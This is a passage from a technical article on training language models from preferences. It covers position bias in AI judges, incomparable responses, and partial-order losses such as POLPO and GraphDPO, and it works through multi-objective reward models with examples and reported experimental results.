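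But many verdicts change with the order of the responses because the judge has a fixed preference for one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of news summaries. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, split more evenly between the two positions.

Position bias can make a judge contradict itself even on clear pairs. Suppose one response leads by $d$, and appearing first adds $b$ to a response's lead. The judge picks the better response with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when it comes second. With $d=3$ and no position effect, both probabilities are 95%. With $b=2$, they become 99% and 73%. Two independent runs, one in each order, would then contradict each other 27% of the time instead of 9%. A developer who recorded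 every contradiction as "incomparable" would discard more than a quarter of these clear preferences.

Averaging the two runs doesn't fully remove the effect of position, because the average here is 86%, not 95%. *OSCAR* (2026) found the same weakening in real verdicts when it measured how strongly a judge responds to differences between the systems being compared. After averaging over both orders, this sensitivity was 54% of its position-adjusted value for Llama 4 Scout and 71% for Gemma 3n E4B.

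Swapping the order of the responses doesn't reveal consistent biases, and neither does asking a person the same question twice. A judge that always prefers the longer summary will pick B, the longer one, in both orders.

A written rubric does not remove order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a rubric in one fixed order with rankings balanced over several orders. The top-ranked response changed for 21–38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's measure.

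Cycles are also an unreliable sign of incomparability. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more violations of transitivity when the systems being compared were close in performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, produced more violations overall, and about as many for distant systems as for close ones. The paper attributes this to a failure to distinguish the outputs at all. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that research on voting has long associated cycles with near-equal options.

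*ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates to fix the problem, with limited improvement. Others combine many verdicts into one ranking, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes. This removes the cycles, but it would also give B a definite place relative to A and C.

### Checking a judge when several verdicts are defensible

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explain why forced choices can mislead them. They distinguish the one answer a person gives on a forced-choice form from the person's response set, which contains every answer the person considers reasonable. For a given item, they write

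$$O=F\,(E\,\theta^{*})$$

where $\theta^{*}$ holds the shares of people with each response set, $E$ describes how often people slip, and $F$ describes how people pick one answer when several seem reasonable. $O$ is the resulting distribution of forced answers. The developer sees only $O$. If 78% of people pick A over B, perhaps 78% firmly prefer A, or perhaps everyone finds both verdicts defensible and tends to decide by accuracy. Guerdan and colleagues assume that $F$ is the same for everyone, which is doubtful if people have different habits.

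Suppose 30 pairs in 100 are incomparable, and people settle them by accuracy 78% of the time. One judge always settles them by length, which favours the less accurate response, and another always by accuracy:

| | Judge that favours length | Judge that favours accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 pairs with a winner | 95% | 85% |
| Agreement with forced picks, all pairs | 73% | 83% |
| Agreement with any defensible verdict, all pairs | 96.5% | 89.5% |

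Forced picks make the second judge look better, even though it makes three times as many mistakes on pairs that have a winner. A judge's length habit is still a fault if its picks go into training data, but the penalty for it shouldn't depend on whether people have a different habit.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected through validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The 34% mentioned earlier comes from the first version, which tested five models on a single task, rating toxicity.

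A panel of AI judges doesn't solve this either, because its unanimity doesn't show that only one verdict is defensible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items on which all nine of its AI judges gave the wrong answer. On average, 35.3% of the human annotators had also chosen the panel's answer, and people were divided over many of these items.

### Prompts and answer formats

A judge's prompt should list "incomparable" as an answer, since some models never give that answer unprompted. It should also separate the possible reasons for not naming a winner. "Not enough information to decide" fits the boiler clause, and "equally good" fits summaries that differ in a few words, but neither fits A and B. A response-set format, in which the judge marks every answer it considers reasonable, might work better than adding another option. A judge that marks both "A is better" and "B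 is better", but not "tie", has shown that there is a conflict even if the prompt never uses the word "incomparable".

Instructions alone probably won't make a judge reliable, since Hosseini and colleagues found that neither worked examples nor explicit instructions against making assumptions reliably fixed their models' errors. A developer should therefore test a judge on pairs with a known relation before using it. These tests can measure how often the judge declines to pick a winner when one response dominates, as with A and C, and how often it picks one when the responses are incomparable, as with A and B.

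Alternatively, the judge could give a verdict on each criterion, and a program could then check whether one response dominates the other. This prevents the judge from settling a conflict by favouring one criterion, but an error on a single criterion can make a comparable pair look incomparable. If one response is better on all three criteria and the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently, 27% of such pairs will look incomparable. Running each comparison in both orders would catch some of these errors. A verdict that changes with the order is best treated as missing, not as evidence that the responses are incomparable.

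None of these studies compares an AI judge's "incomparable" labels with those of human experts on the same responses. One discouraging hint comes from a study of kidney allocation. Hosseini and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that study, cite it as evidence that models don't reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices. To test judges on pairs of responses, experts could mark every verdict they find defensible and then take the small-improvement test. A judge that had learned to recognise incomparability would be undecided about the same pairs as the experts and, like them, would stay undecided after one response is slightly improved.

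## Can training use only the comparisons that hold?

A developer may know which pairs are incomparable because a careful judge marked them or automatic checks found the conflict. The simplest option is then to leave those pairs out of the training data.

In the running example, only the labels on A and C then remain, so coin-toss labels on B no longer pull those two scores together. But this leaves B with no labels, so its score depends on what the model has learned from other prompts. The model may still end up with a strong preference, as DPO did with the near-equal translations.

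### Leaving pairs out

*RESCUE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of partial and full orders. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain the label. Each prompt came with five answers: three from Llama-2-7B, one from GPT-3.5 Turbo and one from a person. The researchers ranked these answers in several ways and added a loss that penalises the model for assigning a higher probability to a lower-ranked answer than to a higher-ranked one. For the partial orders, they sorted the answers into groups and compared only answers from different groups.

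| How the five answers were ranked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ranking, only imitation of the human answer | 84.57% |
| Full order, by similarity to the human answer | 85.15% |
| Full order, by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.14% |
| Partial order: human answer above the others | 85.28% |
| Partial order: correct verdicts above incorrect ones | 86.34% |
| Partial order: human answer, then correct, then incorrect | 86.35% |

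*Averages over four training sets of about 2,000 to 20,000 examples*

Wang and colleagues argue that partial orders are less sensitive to noise because they use only the most clear-cut pairs, but most of their gain over full orders seems to come from knowing which answers were right. The two best partial orders used the correct verdicts, which the similarity ranking did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo had instructions to favour answers that agreed with the human verdict, but it had to work out which ones did. The partial order that ignored correctness beat the full orders by only about 0.1 points. The experiment also didn't involve conflicts between criteria, since the groups formed a ranking with ties, in which every answer in a higher group beat every answer in a lower one.

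Dropping pairs can also throw away useful labels. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, each label recorded which response was better on one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Excluding pairs whose ranking differed between objectives, and using the same labelling budget on other pairs, lowered the average reward for all three models on all three datasets. Without the exclusion, such pairs made up 29–44% of those selected on UltraFeedback, 50–60% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

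This doesn't support keeping forced picks. "A is more accurate than B" and "B is more complete than A" are both true, and a model can learn from each, but a single label ranking B higher overall has no such basis. The experiment also gave the objectives equal weight in training, so the researchers had settled the trade-off themselves. The reward models that supplied the labels also scored the results, which favours any method that uses more of the information those models provide.

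### How ordinary rewards rank everything

Developers can use automatic checks, or verifiers, instead of labellers to find the comparisons that hold. For example, a program can run tests on generated code or count the words in an answer. Developers usually turn the results into one number per response. An all-pass reward is 1 if the response passes every check and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the fraction of checks passed.

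A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training makes each response more or less likely. If accuracy, completeness and format each have a verifier, the three summaries get these values:

| Summary | Checks passed | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | Push from the pass-rate reward |
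|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accuracy, format | 0 | 0.67 | +0.71 |
| B | completeness, format | 0 | 0.67 | +0.71 |
| C | accuracy | 0 | 0.33 | −1.41 |

The all-pass reward is the same for all three responses, so the model learns nothing from them, not even that A improves on C. The pass-rate reward is higher for A than for C, but it is higher for B than for C by the same amount, which the checks don't justify. Like the equal weights earlier, it imposes a complete ranking with ties.

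One defense of both rewards is that each gives its highest possible value to a response that passes every check. The arbitrary comparisons involve only partial successes, and they do harm only if they lead the model away from a complete solution.

### Adding up the permitted rankings

Yamashita and colleagues propose Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which uses only dominance. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt, the verifiers check each one, and the comparisons come from Pareto dominance. POLPO then trains the model to make these comparisons jointly probable, and repeats the process with new responses.

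The scores are the same as in DPO, and Plackett-Luce turns them into a probability for every complete ranking. POLPO adds up the probabilities of the linear extensions, the complete rankings that agree with every comparison that holds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POLPO}}=-\log\sum_{\tau\in \mathrm{LE}}P(\tau\mid x)$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete ranking and $\mathrm{LE}$ is the set of linear extensions. Statisticians had already used this sum to learn from partial rankings when Yamashita and colleagues applied it to language models and verifiers.

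Suppose A has a score of 1 and B and C have scores of 0. Under Plackett-Luce, the ranking A, B, C then has probability

$$\frac{e}{e+1+1}\times\frac{1}{1+1}\approx0.288$$

The table gives all three permitted rankings, along with what happens if B's score rises to 3:

| Permitted ranking | B scores 0 | B scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.288 | 0.109 |
| A, C, B | 0.288 | 0.005 |
| B, A, C | 0.155 | 0.617 |
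| Total | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The total doesn't change, because it is the probability that A comes before C, $\sigma(1)\approx0.731$. To see why, we can imagine that each response has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, with the clocks of higher-scoring responses tending to ring earlier. If the waiting times are exponentially distributed with mean $e^{-\text{score}}$, the order of ringing follows Plackett-Luce exactly. B's clock doesn't affect whether A's rings before C's.

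B therefore does not appear in the loss. Training raises A's score and lowers C's, but does not directly change B's. B's probability can still change, because the same network produces all three summaries and an update that raises A's score also affects similar text.

This also resolves the case that tie labels could not handle, in which summary D is B without the bullet points. POLPO requires only that A score above C and B above D.

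With a single comparison, POLPO's loss is the same as DPO's. So in a dataset where each prompt has just one pair of responses, POLPO amounts to dropping the incomparable pairs and running DPO on the rest. It can do something different only when several comparisons involve the same responses.

A group of 16 responses has about 21 trillion possible rankings, far too many to list. But many of them share the same unfinished business. Once A has taken its place, for example, B and C can follow in either order, and the probabilities of the two orders add up to one. Let $R$ be the set of responses not yet placed and $H(R)$ the probability of placing them all without breaking a comparison. Then $H(\varnothing)=1$ and

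$$H(R)=\sum_{i\in \max(R)}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_j}}\,H(R\setminus\{i\})$$

where $\max(R)$ contains the responses that nothing else in $R$ dominates. For the three summaries, A or B may come first:

$$H(\{A,B,C\})=0.576\times H(\{B,C\})+0.212\times H(\{A,C\})=0.576\times1+0.212\times0.731=0.731$$

C is not a permitted first choice, but it still counts in the denominator. Without it, the probabilities of the permitted choices would always sum to one, and the model would have nothing to learn.

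The calculation is exact and needs one value for each subset, or at most 65,536 values for 16 responses. In the worst case, the time it takes doubles with each extra response, and Yamashita and colleagues capped the number it handles together at 16. In most of their tests, it added about 0.1% or less to the time of a training update compared with GRPO's loss. In a separate benchmark with a smaller model, whole updates with 16 responses took 7% longer.

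### Two simpler losses on the same comparisons

A developer could instead apply DPO's loss to every dominance pair separately. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, take a middle course with a method called GraphDPO. Each response $i$ that dominates at least one other contributes

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j:\,i\succ j}e^{s_j}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce probability of choosing $i$ first from the set containing $i$ and everything it dominates. The full loss is the average of these terms.

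To see how the three losses differ, add summary E, which is in the right format but is neither accurate nor complete. A dominates both C and E, and B also dominates E. These are the probabilities that each loss assigns to some sets of comparisons when all the scores are equal:

| Comparisons | DPO on each pair | GraphDPO | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A over C, A over E | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
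| A over E, B over E | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

DPO multiplies the probabilities as if the comparisons were independent, but comparisons from a single ranking aren't. If A came ahead of E, E probably came late, which makes it more likely that B came ahead of E too. GraphDPO accounts for this dependence when one response beats several others, but not when several responses beat the same one. POLPO accounts for it in both cases. In the last row, POLPO pushes E down with a weight of 0.83, compared with 1 for the sum of the two DPO losses, because the first comparison partly implies the second.

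The case in the last row is very common, since several responses in a group often pass exactly the same checks and all dominate the same weaker response. In the coding experiments, POLPO's loss differed from GraphDPO's by more than a constant factor in about 80–90% of the groups that contained any dominance.

GraphDPO's formula works for any partial order, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on responses sorted into layers, with every response in a higher layer beating every response in a lower one. They propose putting incomparable responses in the same layer, where no comparison between them enters the loss. This doesn't work when A beats C and B is incomparable to both. B would beat C if placed in A's layer, lose to A if placed in C's layer, and do both if placed in a layer between them. For programming tasks, they defined the layers by the fraction of tests passed, so a program that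 passed the first two tests ranked above one that passed only the third. Their experiments therefore avoid ranking tied responses against each other, but still force a winner on many incomparable pairs.

The results suggest that ranking tied answers is harmful. Liu and colleagues compared GraphDPO with PRO, an earlier method that needs a complete ranking and so puts even equally good answers in order. Without the help of reference solutions, GraphDPO scored 92.4% to PRO's 88.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 87.4% to 82.3% on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 72.9% to 68.8% on APPS (programming). On the two mathematics benchmarks, answers were simply right or wrong, so the methods' comparisons differed only in that PRO also compared right answers with each other and wrong answers with each other. GraphDPO also weighs the remaining comparisons differently, which could explain part of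 the gain.

### A toy problem with 60 checks

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a task small enough to calculate the chance of success exactly. A program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. A small table of probabilities, rather than a language model, fills in three lines, each pairing a divisor from 2 to 60 with one of the three words. The program follows the first line that applies. Each number from 1 to 60 is one check, and only two of the roughly 5.5 million possible programs pass them all.

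The researchers gave each method five runs of up to 512,000 sampled programs, then repeated the experiment with other divisors. Two variants of POLPO kept its loss but replaced dominance with comparisons based on pass rate or on complete success. The table counts the runs that reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program:

| Comparisons used | Training method | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
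|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success above the rest | GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | GRPO | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Complete success above the rest | POLPO's loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | POLPO's loss | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dominance | POLPO's loss | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Runs with dominance needed 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. Methods that reward only complete success had nothing to learn from, because no correct program turned up. When the researchers limited the divisors to 15 or less, correct programs turned up by chance, and GRPO with the all-pass reward succeeded in all five runs on the 3-and-5 task. It needed 131,000 programs on average, compared with 82,000 for POLPO.

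The task with 3 and 11 shows how a pass-rate reward can mislead. Between 1 and 60, only 33 is a multiple of both. A program that tests for 3 first and then for 11 returns "Fizz" for 33 and passes the other 59 checks. A second program tests for 33 first and then for 3, but has no line for 11. It handles 33 correctly but fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55, so it passes 56 checks. The second program is missing only one line, yet the pass-rate reward ranks it lower and makes its correct treatment of 33 less likely. Dominance leaves the two programs unranked because each passes a check that the other fails.

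Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. After 153,600 programs, GRPO with the pass-rate reward passed 98% of checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. That chance was 99% for POLPO. Here the forced comparisons led training away from a complete solution, even though they agreed with dominance about what a complete solution was.

### Results with language models

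Yamashita and colleagues then trained two sizes of Qwen3 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The model wrote eight programs per problem during training. The table shows the share of 500 new problems on which the trained model's program passed every test, with the average and standard deviation over three runs:

| Comparisons used | Training method | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
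|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 30.00% | 62.40% |
| Complete success above the rest | GRPO | 41.47 ± 0.95% | 66.53 ± 0.31% |
| Pass rate | GRPO | 42.47 ± 0.64% | 66.60 ± 0.53% |
| Dominance | GRPO | 40.53 ± 0.42% | 66.20 ± 0.35% |
| Complete success above the rest | POLPO's loss | 39.93 ± 1.70% | 66.40 ± 0.69% |
| Pass rate | POLPO's loss | 42.00 ± 1.91% | 67.40 ± 2.11% |
| Dominance | POLPO's loss | 44.73 ± 0.61% | 67.93 ± 0.83% |
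| Dominance | DPO on each pair | 39.73 ± 2.30% | 66.27 ± 0.76% |
| Dominance | GraphDPO | 41.27 ± 1.42% | 65.87 ± 0.99% |

POLPO did best with both models. It beat GRPO with the pass-rate reward by 2.3 points on the smaller model, several times the variation between runs, and by 1.3 points on the larger one. Models trained with POLPO also passed more individual tests on average. The larger model passed 75.5% with POLPO and 71.2% with the pass-rate reward.

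On the introductory problems of APPS, where the number of tests varies, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with POLPO solved 25.9%. The best alternative, another reinforcement learning method with an all-pass reward, reached 24.3%. GRPO reached 23.6% with the all-pass reward and 23.3% with the pass rate. DPO on dominance pairs and GraphDPO came last, at 21.7% and 21.8%. These figures come from one training run each and 1,000 test problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

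The researchers also trained this model on a third set of problems, AceCode, and tested it on two outside benchmarks. POLPO came first or tied on all of them, but the margins were small. On the stricter version of HumanEval, its lead of 1.8 points was three problems out of 164.

For instruction following, Yamashita and colleagues used the three sets of prompts described earlier and counted the responses that met every requirement, which on MathIF included a correct answer.

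| Method | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 56.4 ± 0.8% | 88.3 ± 0.2% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 57.1 ± 1.7% | 89.1 ± 1.0% | 30.7% |
| GraphDPO on dominance | 59.6 ± 2.2% | 89.7 ± 0.8% | 24.8% |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 61.0 ± 0.6% | 89.0 ± 0.4% | 31.9% |
| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2% | 90.1 ± 0.7% | 33.8% |

On IFM5, POLPO and plain DPO on dominance pairs did about equally well, and both beat the two rewards by around 4 points. A developer with this kind of data could get nearly all the benefit from plain DPO, the simpler method. On MulDimIF, the five methods scored within 2 points of each other. On MathIF, POLPO beat DPO by eight examples out of 420.

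### Is it the order or the loss?

POLPO differs from GRPO in which comparisons it uses and how it learns from them. The MBPP table helps to separate the two. With POLPO's loss, dominance scored 2.7 points higher than pass rate for the smaller model and 0.5 points higher for the larger. With GRPO's update, dominance scored 1.9 and 0.4 points lower. With dominance held fixed, POLPO's loss scored 5.0 and 1.7 points higher than DPO. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement seems to need both the dominance order and the summed likelihood.

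The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak on MBPP, because incomparable programs are so rare there. Each problem has only three tests, and when one program in a group passes more tests than another, it usually passes all the tests the other passes. At most about 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger model's contained both incomparable programs and some dominance. In nearly all the other groups, dominance and pass rate give the same ranking, so the two versions of POLPO trained on the same comparisons almost all the time. Small differences can accumulate over training, but with three runs and a standard deviation of 1.9 points for the pass-rate version, some of the 2.7-point gap may be luck.

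Such groups were more common on APPS and AceCode, at 14–23%, but the researchers didn't run the pass-rate version of POLPO there or on instruction following. So no experiment on those tasks varies the order while keeping the loss the same. If respecting incomparability were the main source of the gains, we might expect larger gains where conflicts are more common. Before training, conflicts were more than three times as common on MulDimIF as on IFM5, yet POLPO's lead over the pass-rate reward was 1.0 points on MulDimIF and 4.2 on IFM5. Scores near 90% leave less room for improvement, so this comparison isn't decisive.

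Differences in learning rate also make the results harder to interpret. The researchers chose a rate for each main method by testing several on held-out problems, but they didn't do this for the variants. The pass-rate version of POLPO used the rate chosen for POLPO with dominance. The complete-success version used GRPO's rate, which was lower than POLPO's by a factor of 2.5 for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one, so its poor result could reflect slower learning.

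The toy problem gives the clearest evidence that the order matters. All the versions of POLPO there used the same loss, learning rate and starting point, and conflicts between the 60 checks were easy to produce. With divisors up to 15, dominance succeeded in all five runs on the 3-and-5 task, while pass rate succeeded in only one. Real tasks may not contain many traps like the number 33.

The two teams also disagree about GraphDPO. Liu and colleagues found that it beat GRPO on APPS by about 4 points, while Yamashita and colleagues found that it scored about 2 points lower. They used different models and different parts of APPS, and one team ranked programs by pass rate while the other used dominance. Each team found that its own method did better, which is common in this field and a reason to wait for independent tests.

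### When the comparisons run out

POLPO gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another. If the model writes only summaries like A and B, each group shows that accuracy and completeness are both possible, but POLPO cannot use that information. A pass-rate reward wouldn't help with these two either, since both pass two checks. If it did favour one of them, though, it would at least change the model.

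Yamashita and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation, though it rarely mattered in their experiments, where about 1% of groups had different results but no dominance. A larger problem appeared later in training. On APPS, the share of groups that POLPO could learn from fell from 76% to 54%, while for the pass-rate reward it stayed between about 69% and 79%. Part of the drop came from problems that the model had learned to solve every time, from which no method can learn. Among the remaining groups, POLPO's share fell from 84% to 73%.

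More checks make the problem worse. If two responses each pass every check half the time, independently, one dominates the other in

$$2\left(\tfrac34\right)^k-2\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

of pairs. That is 11% for 10 checks and 0.6% for 20. A group of 16 responses has 120 pairs, so with 20 such checks it would contain fewer than one usable comparison on average. Real checks are correlated, which slows the decline, but it still happens. *STAGE* (2026), which trains models on many preferences at once, describes an attempt to keep only pairs in which the winner scored at least as high on all 15 dimensions. The researchers sampled 16 responses for each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 2.4 million possible pairs. After this filter and some further sampling rules, fewer than 2,000 training examples remained. They gave up on strict dominance and instead treated a large model's responses as winners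 over a small model's.

A developer could create comparisons by editing responses. Repairing C's format produces A, which dominates C by construction, as in the small-improvement test. Yamashita and colleagues suggest looking for ways to sample responses that reveal more such improvements, but they haven't tested any. As noted earlier, the Bradley-Terry model may not suit pairs made by editing.

Dominance is also only as reliable as the checks that define it. Suppose a summary is accurate, complete and well formatted, but so full of legal jargon that the tenant can't follow it. It passes all three checks and therefore dominates A, although many readers would prefer A. A check for readability would make the two incomparable, but each added check leaves fewer comparisons to learn from. A pass-rate reward also misses whatever the checks miss, but it doesn't run short of comparisons.

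Verifier errors can create false comparisons. Two responses that pass the same checks should stay unranked, but a single wrong verdict makes one appear to dominate the other. If each of five checks is independently wrong 2% of the time, about 17% of such pairs would be falsely ranked. Code tests are usually more reliable than that, but an AI judge that checks each criterion may not be.

Human labels would be even harder to use this way. When people compare responses one pair at a time, their picks can form a cycle. No complete ranking agrees with a cycle, so the sum over linear extensions is zero and POLPO's loss is undefined. This problem can't arise when the comparisons come from dominance between test results. GraphDPO's loss remains defined even with a cycle, and Liu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain comparisons a weight between 0 and 1, but they haven't tested this or tried GraphDPO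 on noisy human preferences. A developer who wants to use POLPO with human labels would probably have to ask people for a verdict on each criterion and derive the comparisons from those, as with AI judges.

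## Can a reward model represent incomparability?

POLPO leaves incomparable pairs out of the loss, but it still gives each response one score, so it ranks A and B anyway. A reward model needs a different kind of output to represent that neither is better.

Take the four summaries again. A beats C, B beats D, and the other four pairs are incomparable. No single score can represent this, even if the model treats small gaps as ties. Two scores can, provided that one response counts as better only when it is higher on both:

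| Summary | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

The first score ranks the summaries A, C, B, D and the second ranks them B, D, A, C. Both rankings are linear extensions, and they agree only on A over C and B over D. Two scores are enough here although the summaries differ on three criteria. Drago and colleagues note that finding the smallest number of scores that works is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of responses grows. In practice a developer would choose a number, and one score per criterion is the obvious choice.

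### A separate score for each criterion

The most direct way to get several scores is to ask labellers about each criterion separately. Drago and colleagues list several projects that did this. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collected feedback on different categories of error. *Safe RLHF* (2024) used separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) combined ratings of several attributes with preferences, and *LEMUR* (2026) has a separate teacher for each objective.

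With comparisons of this kind, each criterion $k$ gets its own score $r_k$ and its own copy of the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w^{(k)})-r_k(x,y_l^{(k)})\big)$$

where $y_w^{(k)}$ and $y_l^{(k)}$ are the winner and loser on that criterion. "A is more accurate" and "B is more complete" now train different scores, so they no longer pull against each other. To find out whether two responses are incomparable, a program checks whether each is ahead on something.

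That check needs a margin for error. A and C differ only in format, but if small errors put A slightly above or below C at random on the first two criteria, A scores higher on both only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the pair looks incomparable.

The bigger problem comes in training a language model, because reinforcement learning maximises one number. The developer therefore usually combines the scores in a weighted sum. This restores the total order, as in the earlier table of weighted sums, and the weights decide B's place in it. Even weights that make A and B tie don't represent incomparability, because the slightest improvement to either response breaks the tie.

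Separate scores are still an improvement on forced picks, because the weights are written down for people to debate and a developer can change them without collecting new labels. Drago and colleagues describe methods that train one model to take the weights as an input, so that they can be set after training. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) instead show the weights to the labeller and ask which option is better under them. Drago and colleagues object that a labeller can't apply numerical weights without first putting numbers on the options, which is the burden that comparisons were supposed to remove.

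A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose summary A scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for completeness, B scores the reverse, and F scores 4 on both. Neither A nor B dominates F, but F never gets the highest total, whatever the weights. If the weights sum to 1, F totals 4 and the better of A and B totals at least 5. The mathematical defence is that a model can pick A or B by coin toss, which averages 5 on each criterion and beats F on both. But the tenant with the rental contract reads only one summary, and A and B each have a serious fault.

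An alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, measures how far a response falls short of the best available value on each criterion, weights those shortfalls, and scores the response by the largest. With equal weights, F's largest shortfall is 6 and the others' is 10, so F wins. Drago and colleagues cite 2024 work by Qiu and colleagues, who favour this rule for controlling which trade-off a trained policy makes. But the rule still needs weights and produces a single number.

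Labellers could also pick one winner and say why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried this with robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. If labellers always prefer picking up a large red box to picking up a small blue one, their choices don't show whether size or colour matters, but a short reason does. The method splits the reward into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder, and trains the matching part to explain the choice. In that part, "A, because it is accurate" and "B, because it is complete" don't contradict each other. However, one version of the method also pushes the remainders of the two options to be equal. That would be wrong for A and B, because when the reason is accuracy, B's lead on completeness belongs to the remainder. The two parts also add up to one reward, so the final output still ranks A and B.

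### Learning several scores from four labels

Separate verdicts cost more labelling time. Drago and colleagues ask how much a developer could learn from one verdict per pair if the form had four options: better, worse, equal and incomparable. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model connects those labels to $d$ hidden scores. Let $\delta_k$ be the first response's lead on criterion $k$, and $\bar\delta$ the average lead. Each label gets a weight:

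$$\begin{aligned}
\text{better:}&\quad \exp\Big(\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\\
\text{worse:}&\quad \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\\
\text{equal:}&\quad \exp(\alpha)\\
\text{incomparable:}&\quad \exp\Big(\gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k(\delta_k-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of a label is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the labeller answers "equal" or "incomparable". The square root measures how unevenly the leads are spread across the criteria, and the conflict sensitivity $\gamma$ sets how strongly that matters.

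Take two criteria, accuracy and completeness, with $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$. If the first response leads by 2 on accuracy and trails by 2 on completeness, the leads add up to zero and their spread is $\sqrt{4+4}\approx2.83$. The four weights are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.9, so the probability of "incomparable" is $16.9/20.6\approx82\%$. If the first response leads by 2 on both criteria, the spread is zero. The weights are then 7.39, 0.14, 1.65 and 1, so the probability of "better" is 73%.

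| Lead on accuracy and completeness | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| 2 and 2 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 4 and 0 | 28% | 1% | 6% | 65% |

The formula gets the last row wrong. A response that is more accurate and equally complete dominates the other, but the formula makes "incomparable" the most likely label because it measures how much the leads differ and ignores whether they favor different responses. Drago and colleagues prove that with two criteria this can't happen if $\gamma$ is below $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the probability of "better" in that row rises to 56% and "incomparable" falls to 31%. With three criteria, $\gamma$ has to be below about 0.61 to prevent this error and above about 0.31 to keep some severe conflicts from producing a winner. With four or more criteria,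 no value of $\gamma$ meets both requirements.

Within the permitted range, the formula is more lenient than Pareto dominance. Suppose the first response leads by $a$ on one criterion and trails by $b$ on the other, with $\beta=0$. "Better" is then likelier than "incomparable" when

$$\frac{a-b}{2}>\frac{\gamma\,(a+b)}{\sqrt2}$$

For $\gamma=0.5$, the lead must be at least 5.8 times the deficit. That seems about right for the summary that gets the rent wrong by a factor of ten, since labellers would pick the other summary despite its missing clause. As $\gamma$ approaches 0.71, the required ratio grows without limit, and the formula approaches strict dominance.

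It can also represent the four summaries that defeated tie labels. Keep $\gamma=0.5$ and give A the scores (16, 4), B (4, 16), C (12, 0) and D (0, 12):

| Pair | Lead of the first summary | First is better | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, or B and D | 4 and 4 | 95% | 2% |
| A and B, or C and D | 12 and −12 | under 1% | over 99% |
| A and D | 16 and −8 | 1% | 99% |
| C and B | 8 and −16 | under 1% | 99% |

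"Incomparable" labels on B no longer pull the scores of A and C together, because the model can fit those labels by adjusting the spread of the scores without changing their sum.

### What four labels can't reveal

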